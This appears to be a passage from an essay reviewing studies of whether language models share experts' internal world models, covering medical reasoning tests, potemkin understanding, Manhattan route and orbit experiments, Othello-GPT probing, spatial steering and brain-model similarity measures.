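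Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, designed a test that can partly separate these errors. They used 194 real emergency cases in which evidence arrives in stages and the test-taker updates several competing diagnoses each time. If a doctor answers i and the model answers j, the penalty is:

|i − j| / 4

The penalty is 0.25 for answering +2 when the doctor said +1, and 1 for answering −2 when the doctor said +2. The researchers also found that two emergency doctors gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. A model could therefore disagree with a doctor on nearly half the items and still be about as close to that doctor as a colleague.

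A more recent study by Rao and colleagues, which presented cases in stages, found a similar weakness. Language models were accurate at final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible diagnoses (HealthDay, 2026). Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the 21 models were still weak at this when information was lacking, although diagnostic accuracy with full information has been improving. A doctor's internal model of disease should be especially useful when the evidence is incomplete, so success on complete cases may be weak evidence that a language model has a similar one. But the study didn't reword questions, and people also find fuller cases easier.

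### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A teacher can use a few questions to judge whether someone understands haiku, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who believes the lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams for people depend on this limited range of misunderstandings, and that language models may misunderstand in other ways.

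They call any way of sorting examples and definitions into right and wrong an interpretation of the concept. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which:

if f is in F_h and f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. If the interpretations a language model can have, F_l, are the same as those people can have, F_h, then correct answers show that the model understands it too. But if a model can have an interpretation that no person would have, it might answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

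They conclude that an exam for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand in the ways people do. That is slightly too strong. A model could misunderstand haiku in a way no person would and still fail the exam by giving a wrong definition. The exam is valid as long as no misunderstanding a model might have would let it pass every question. But nobody has a list of those misunderstandings, so the practical warning is sound. It also applies directly to the inference that a language model shares the experts' internal model, since a language model may be able to pass without the right internal model even if people can't.

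Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. When asked whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) They also failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that the poem didn't rhyme.

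These errors could come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or from having no stable idea at all. To find out which, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, but DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time and o3-mini 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied concepts about as often as the others, so it may have had a fairly stable understanding that differed from the markers'. That would at least be compatible with an internal model.

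The claim that people wouldn't fail in this way rests on mistakes that seem absurd for a person, such as the poem. The claim is convincing for those mistakes but not for all 32 concepts. For some items, the models had to judge whether an anonymous Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree about whether a post shows it. People can also know a principle and misapply it, like the physics student who put momentum problems under "conservation of energy". Measuring how unusual the models' failures are would require giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

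### Different routes to the same place

Researchers can write down the correct internal model of a city or a board game, so they can test for it much more precisely than in medicine, where they have to guess what it would look like. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and the compass direction to take at each intersection. The training data did not include the map itself, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks trained on the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers, some on slightly altered shortest routes, and some on random routes.

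The usual way to evaluate such a network is to check whether its suggested next move is legal. The paper shows that a program can do well on this test without keeping track of the board. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks kept track of where the driver was:

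1. Pick an intersection and a destination.
2. Find two different routes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to that intersection.
3. Find the continuations C(s) that the network accepts after each route, counting a continuation if every step in it has a probability above 1%.
4. Check whether C(s₁) = C(s₂).

A driver with a map would accept the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, because it doesn't matter how she got there. In a second test, the routes ended at different intersections. Some continuations are possible from one intersection but not the other, and the researchers measured what share of these differences the network detected. Finally, they created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one.

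| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-place pairs treated alike | Differences between places detected | Routes completed with a 10% chance of a random detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered shortest | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But even a 1% chance of a detour at each step reduced the share of routes it completed from 99% to 69%. When the researchers drew the map implied by directions from the network trained on random routes, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

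The same-place test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but not after the other. The random-route network's 50% result therefore doesn't mean that half of its directions were wrong. That network completed 97% of its routes even when half of the turns were random detours, so it evidently had useful information about the streets. The other networks were trained only on nearly optimal routes, which may be why they handled detours poorly.

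Vafa and colleagues also applied the two tests to ordinary language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues for a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the answer without consistently tracking which of the six arrangements were still possible.

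### From predicting orbits to Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has anything like Newton's mechanics. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly.

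They then gave it a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn to predict forces. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on a larger collection of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers ran the program on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law.

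The researchers also ran a more general version of the test that doesn't depend on forces. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset and looked at its predictions for new orbits. A network that used Newton's description would tend to give similar predictions for physically similar situations. This one often gave different predictions even when the situations were very similar, and it often gave similar predictions when they were very different.

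Part of the task was probably unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier star, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from the positions. But in the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces for each planet, which removed the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was wrong again.

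A better objection is that the network didn't need forces to predict the orbits. The simulated planets followed ellipses and didn't affect one another, so something like Kepler's description was enough to predict them perfectly. Kepler would have failed the force test too, although he surely had an internal model of the solar system. The study is therefore good evidence that the network lacked Newton's model, but not that it had no model at all.

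The paper's results for the board game Othello fit this interpretation. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the moves often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict moves.

The networks trained on routes and orbits were small, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. A language model learns from physics textbooks as well as tables of positions, so it can read statements of Newton's law and see it applied to many problems. The small networks' failures therefore can't show that a large language model lacks Newtonian mechanics. But they weaken the compression argument, because they show that a network can predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the structure that produced it. More varied training data might help. In the taxi experiment, the network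 trained on the most varied routes learned the most about the city, and language models train on far more varied material than either group of networks.

### How much the failures count against a shared model

People fail changed questions too. Many participants in Ivanova and colleagues' study, like some in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, thought that turning around changes which way north is. The models' drop should therefore be compared with the experts' drop on the same changes. If doctors fell from 90% to 75% on the questions without the expected answer (invented figures), DeepSeek-R1's drop of nine points would be smaller than theirs, but Llama's drop of 38 would still be much larger. The script concordance results are the strongest evidence of a difference from experts because they include doctors.

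Newer models have also done better on some of these tests. The two reasoning models lost the fewest MedQA questions, and two such models contradicted themselves least about their own examples. GPT-5.2 did better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions. But the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o on the script concordance questions. In a separate test by Mancoridis and colleagues, models wrote and answered new questions about a concept, then graded their own answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o's.

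A smaller drop doesn't always mean a better internal model. Developers may have trained newer models on questions with "None of the other answers" or on lists of puzzles that earlier models failed. The caretaker could likewise learn a second list of answers for the building with the walled-up door. Researchers can make such training less likely to affect the results by inventing new changes for each test, or by choosing from so many changes that nobody could train on all of them, as with random detours in Manhattan.

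A flawed internal model is still an internal model. Doctors have incomplete pictures of the body, and the random-route network could get round detours even though its internal model contained impossible streets. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a language model has some internal model of a domain. They are stronger evidence against the claim that its model has the same structure as the experts', especially when it fails after a change that experts would handle easily. A taxi driver might forget a one-way street, but her directions from a corner wouldn't depend on which route she had taken to get there.

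## What has been found inside the models, and how it compares with experts

Tests with changed questions still measure only a system's answers. With a neural network, researchers can also read and change any number it computes on the way to an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a game of Othello to explain what this adds. An unseen caller keeps announcing next moves, and nearly all of them are legal. The caller might have memorised which moves tend to follow which. Then you find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows exactly where the discs are in your game, and you conclude that the caller is keeping track of the board.

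Such a grid would be a remarkable coincidence if the caller were working from memorised sequences, so it is much better evidence than another hundred legal moves. You could test this further by swapping one seed. If the next calls were legal on the altered grid but not on your board, the caller must be using the grid.

### What counts as finding a model in a network

Li and colleagues require that a simple function can read a world model from the activations but not from the input. They define two further properties. A world model is "emergent" if an equally simple function couldn't recover it from the output either. This excludes cases in which the task itself forces the network to represent something, as when a network that labels reviews as positive or negative represents the reviewer's opinion. A world model is "causal" if changing it changes the output as predicted.

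Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The value of one neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best programs of the time, and looking up that value is about as simple as a function can be. The next character contains almost no information about the reviewer's mood, so the network's model of it is emergent. It is less clear that the network did much to learn this model, because a count of words like "great" and "awful" would already separate many reviews. It is a matter of judgement whether such a count is an equally simple function.

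To test for causality, Radford and colleagues held the neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote. At zero it wrote negative reviews, and at one it wrote positive ones. Let z be the network's activations, f₂ the rest of its computation, g the function that reads the neuron, h a person's judgement of the finished text, and φ₂ a rule that predicts this judgement from the neuron. The neuron is causal if:

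h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Someone who reads the review and someone who looks only at the neuron should agree on whether the review is positive or negative. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so it explains little about the output beyond its tone.

The causal condition matters because a probe can find information that a network never uses. The caretaker might have a floor plan in a drawer that he never opens. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in human vision. Researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

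Li and colleagues speculate that a general-purpose language model has at best "local" world models, which operate only for some subjects. A language model might use a model of blood circulation when a text is about the heart, but have no comparable model of tax law. If so, researchers would have to look for experts' models one field at a time.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

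In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received no rules or information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another version without games that began with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

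The researchers then trained a probe for each square to determine from the activations whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Each wrong move counts as two errors, because the network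 includes an illegal move and leaves out a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

The researchers also tried a thousand altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was even lower, at 0.06. These results are the most convincing part of the study because the network can't have memorised games containing those boards.

The Othello interventions also avoid a common problem. Hu and colleagues point out that switching off part of a system may show that the part matters without showing what it does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden breakdown apparently reflects disruption to other regions. The Othello researchers had predicted exactly which moves would become legal, and general disruption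 wouldn't have produced those moves.

### Later work on board games

Othello-GPT represents the board more simply than its creators thought, but it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc this way, from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and representing discs relative to the current player means it can use the same rule for each. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which worked as well as the method Othello-GPT's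 creators had used.

Researchers who had stopped after the first linear probes failed would have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Probes for experts' concepts could mislead researchers in the same way. If a language model represented the circulation accurately but not in a cardiologist's terms, a probe for those terms would do badly.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes work even on an Othello-GPT with one layer instead of eight. Some of the board state must therefore be fairly easy to compute from the moves, so finding it in the larger network is less impressive.

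According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research indicates that the network first updates its picture of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that it may use a shortcut, because late in the game most empty squares are legal moves. Even then, changing the board in the activations still changed the predictions, with an average error of 0.112. The network seems to use both the board and a shortcut, much as experts seem to work out some answers and recognise others.

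Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They learned a mapping from one network's activations to another's, as researchers do to match words in two languages, to avoid relying on probes. The networks represented the board in very similar ways, and even a mapping learned without matched examples paired positions with an accuracy of up to 99%. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network or of the probes.

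The networks did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. After training on all the random games, fewer than 0.1% of their single moves were illegal, but the figure for two moves was 2.8% to 6.2%. On games from human championships, the figure rose from 3.3–13.7% for one move to 21.9–37.2% for two. A system that could work out how its own move changes the board should have less trouble with the next one. The networks may therefore represent the current board better than the effects of a move, although the unfamiliar task may also have worsened their results.

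*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess. Linear probes recovered the positions of the pieces, and editing this information shifted the probabilities of moves in predictable ways.

These studies are good evidence that a network can acquire an internal model just by predicting sequences, but the model they found isn't specific to experts. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can see where each player's discs are. Masters also notice things that beginners don't, such as the familiar arrangements that Chase and Simon's chess master remembered.

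Li and colleagues came closest to looking for this kind of knowledge. They measured how much each square's state affected a network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost all ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on about 112,000 championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. But they didn't compare this pattern with what strong players look at. Probes also read the board less accurately from the championship network, with an error rate of 9.4% at best, presumably in part because it had trained on far fewer games.

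### Spatial relations in a general language model

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a model of physical space in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes identified the relation in a sentence almost perfectly from the model's activations.

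By the criteria for a world model, this is weak evidence on its own, because the relation is already in the input and a program that searched for the word "above" would do just as well.

Each spatial relation, such as "above", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If this space worked like ordinary space, "above" and "below" would point in opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" would give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full space, the sum was 67 degrees away from that direction, where 0 would be a perfect match and 90 would mean no relation. The angle fell to 7 degrees when the researchers used principal component analysis to keep only the few directions along which the data vary most.

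Tehenan and colleagues interpret this as a tidy spatial system inside a much larger space. They may be right, but reducing thousands of dimensions to three could also make the angles look tidier. Repeating the analysis with six unrelated words would show how much of the improvement comes from the method.

The researchers also tried to steer the model. They added a relation's direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. If x is the original pattern of activations, v the direction and α a number that sets the strength of the push, the new pattern is:

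x′ = x + αv

| Relation | Answers that followed the steering, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Steering succeeded 74.3% of the time overall, but it almost always failed for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain the failure for "behind", which is one word. In the full space, "in front" and "behind" also looked less like opposites than the other two pairs did. The model may have represented depth less well than height or left and right.

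It is also unclear what the successful steering changed. Tehenan and colleagues pushed the model towards "above" and then asked it for the direction, so they may only have made it more likely to produce that word. The Othello researchers instead edited a disc and observed which moves the model then treated as legal.

In *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learned several versions of Othello, rotating the activations in any of the first seven layers brought the network's performance on another version close to its normal level. The same rotation in the eighth and last layer worked well for the first move but got worse as the game went on. By that layer, the network has already computed the position under the original version, so the rotation can only relabel its output.

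A better test of spatial knowledge would check whether changing one position in the model's activations also changes the positions that depend on it. Suppose a cup is above a table and a lamp is on the opposite side of the table from the cup. If researchers changed the cup's position to "below" in the activations, the model should then place the lamp above the table. A similar test in medicine could start with a description of a patient with a leaking heart valve. Researchers would remove the representation of the leak from the model's activations and check whether its predictions about the heart murmur, blood pressure and breathlessness all changed as a cardiologist would expect.

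### Comparing similarity tables

Researchers often use representational similarity analysis to compare a network's internal structure with people's. They make one table of how similar each pair of items is for the network and another for people, then correlate the two. In this invented example, cardiologists and lay people rate the similarity of four conditions from 0 to 10. The language model's figures are the similarities between its activations for those conditions, converted to the same scale.

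| Pair | Cardiologists | Lay people | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina and heart attack | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Angina and heartburn | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Angina and stomach ulcer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart attack and heartburn | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Heart attack and stomach ulcer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heartburn and stomach ulcer | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The cardiologists group the conditions by the organ involved, while the lay people are more influenced by where it hurts. The model's column correlates with the cardiologists' at 0.91 and with the lay people's at 0.78, although the two groups correlate with each other at only 0.47. The 0.91 is weaker evidence of an expert's view than it looks, because much of the agreement comes from things that everyone knows, such as that angina is more like a heart attack than like an ulcer. Only the three pairs that include heartburn clearly separate the groups, and on those the model's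 ratings fall between the two.

A study of expertise would therefore need a lay comparison group and many items on which the two groups differ. Physics problems like those Chi and colleagues used would be a good choice, because experts and novices sort them very differently. Neither the Othello studies nor the spatial study compares a network with experts as distinct from lay people.

The scores also depend on the measure. Correlating only the rank order of the pairs in the example would raise the model's correlation with the cardiologists from 0.91 to 0.99. Similarity tables leave out a lot that an internal model needs. The similarity between a blocked artery and a heart attack is the same in both directions, so a table can't show which causes the other.

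Another approach is to predict one system's activity from the other's, but the result again depends on the measure. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, compared image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In the middle layers, a linear formula predicted one network's activations from another's almost perfectly just before a routine step that brings negative values close to zero, but only moderately well after it. A researcher who measured only after this step could have concluded that near-identical networks represented images quite differently.

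Thobani and colleagues propose comparing a network with a brain using the strictest kind of formula that still accurately predicts one animal's brain activity from another's. They also want prediction to work in both directions, because a network that represented everything a brain does and much more might predict the brain's activity well, but the brain's activity wouldn't predict the network's.

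### As similar as experts are to one another

No two people's brains respond identically, so a network shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a network should be as similar to individual brains as those brains are to one another, in both its behaviour and its internal activity. On a given measure, the network passes if its differences from individuals are statistically indistinguishable from the differences between individuals, and aren't systematically larger.

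Networks already come close to this standard on some data. For example, they reach about 90% of the level that other macaques set in a brain area involved in recognising objects. They do worse on hearing, language and physical understanding.

Feather and colleagues weren't writing about experts. If their standard were applied to experts, the models that beat the neuroscientists on BrainBench would fail it, because it requires similar behaviour. Feather and colleagues accept this consequence for brains, and note that people generally don't consider superhuman systems brain-like. But a language model could share the neuroscientists' internal model of the brain and still beat them because it remembers more papers. The part of the standard about internal structure therefore matters more for deciding whether a language model shares experts' internal model.

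This part would be stricter if the experts agreed more closely. If half of a group of psychiatrists thought about depression in terms of brain chemistry and half in terms of life events, they would differ so much on average that a language model could pass without resembling either half. Researchers could compare the model with each half separately. They could also give lay people the same test, since passing wouldn't show expertise if most lay people passed.

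Studies of experts also tend to be small. With three experts, there are three differences between experts and three between the model and an expert. Even if the model differed from every expert more than any two experts differed from each other, a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, which researchers wouldn't usually count as significant. Requiring that the model's differences not be systematically larger helps, but an average of three differences is unreliable.

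A model could also be more similar to the experts than they are to one another. Suppose each expert's similarity table combines a shared view of the field with individual quirks, and any two experts' tables correlate at 0.5. A model with exactly the shared view would correlate with each expert at √0.5, or about 0.71. Feather and colleagues expect something like this from models that learn from many people and come to reflect an "average" brain. A language model trained on thousands of cardiologists' articles might be one. Read strictly, the standard would fail such a model for being too similar to the experts, even though there would be good reason to say it shares their internal model.

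Deciding what to measure in the experts is also difficult. Researchers can read a language model's activations directly, but not a cardiologist's thoughts about a valve. They could scan her brain while she considers a case, but the scans would be noisy and would pick up activity unrelated to the case. Similarity ratings are easier to collect, but they are another kind of answer, and she might give them without using the internal model she uses for diagnosis.

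### An accurate model that isn't the experts' model

A network could pass every test for an internal model and still not have the experts' model. Hu and colleagues warn that a network may compute differently from the process that generated its training data, so what researchers find inside it is only a hypothesis about the world. Researchers should be equally cautious about using those findings to infer how experts think. For example, a probe that found Kepler's ellipses in a network would have found a real model of the solar system, but not Newton's.

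To tell such models apart, researchers need interventions for which the models predict different results. Suppose one network represents the circulation as pressures and flows, and another as a table of which symptoms accompany which faults. If researchers edited each network's activations to represent a leaking valve, both might respond correctly, because the table has an entry for that fault. If the edit also made the blood slightly thicker, the first network could work out the combined effect, but the second would need an entry for that combination. Researchers could then compare both responses with cardiologists' predictions for the same changes to see which network is more like the cardiologists.
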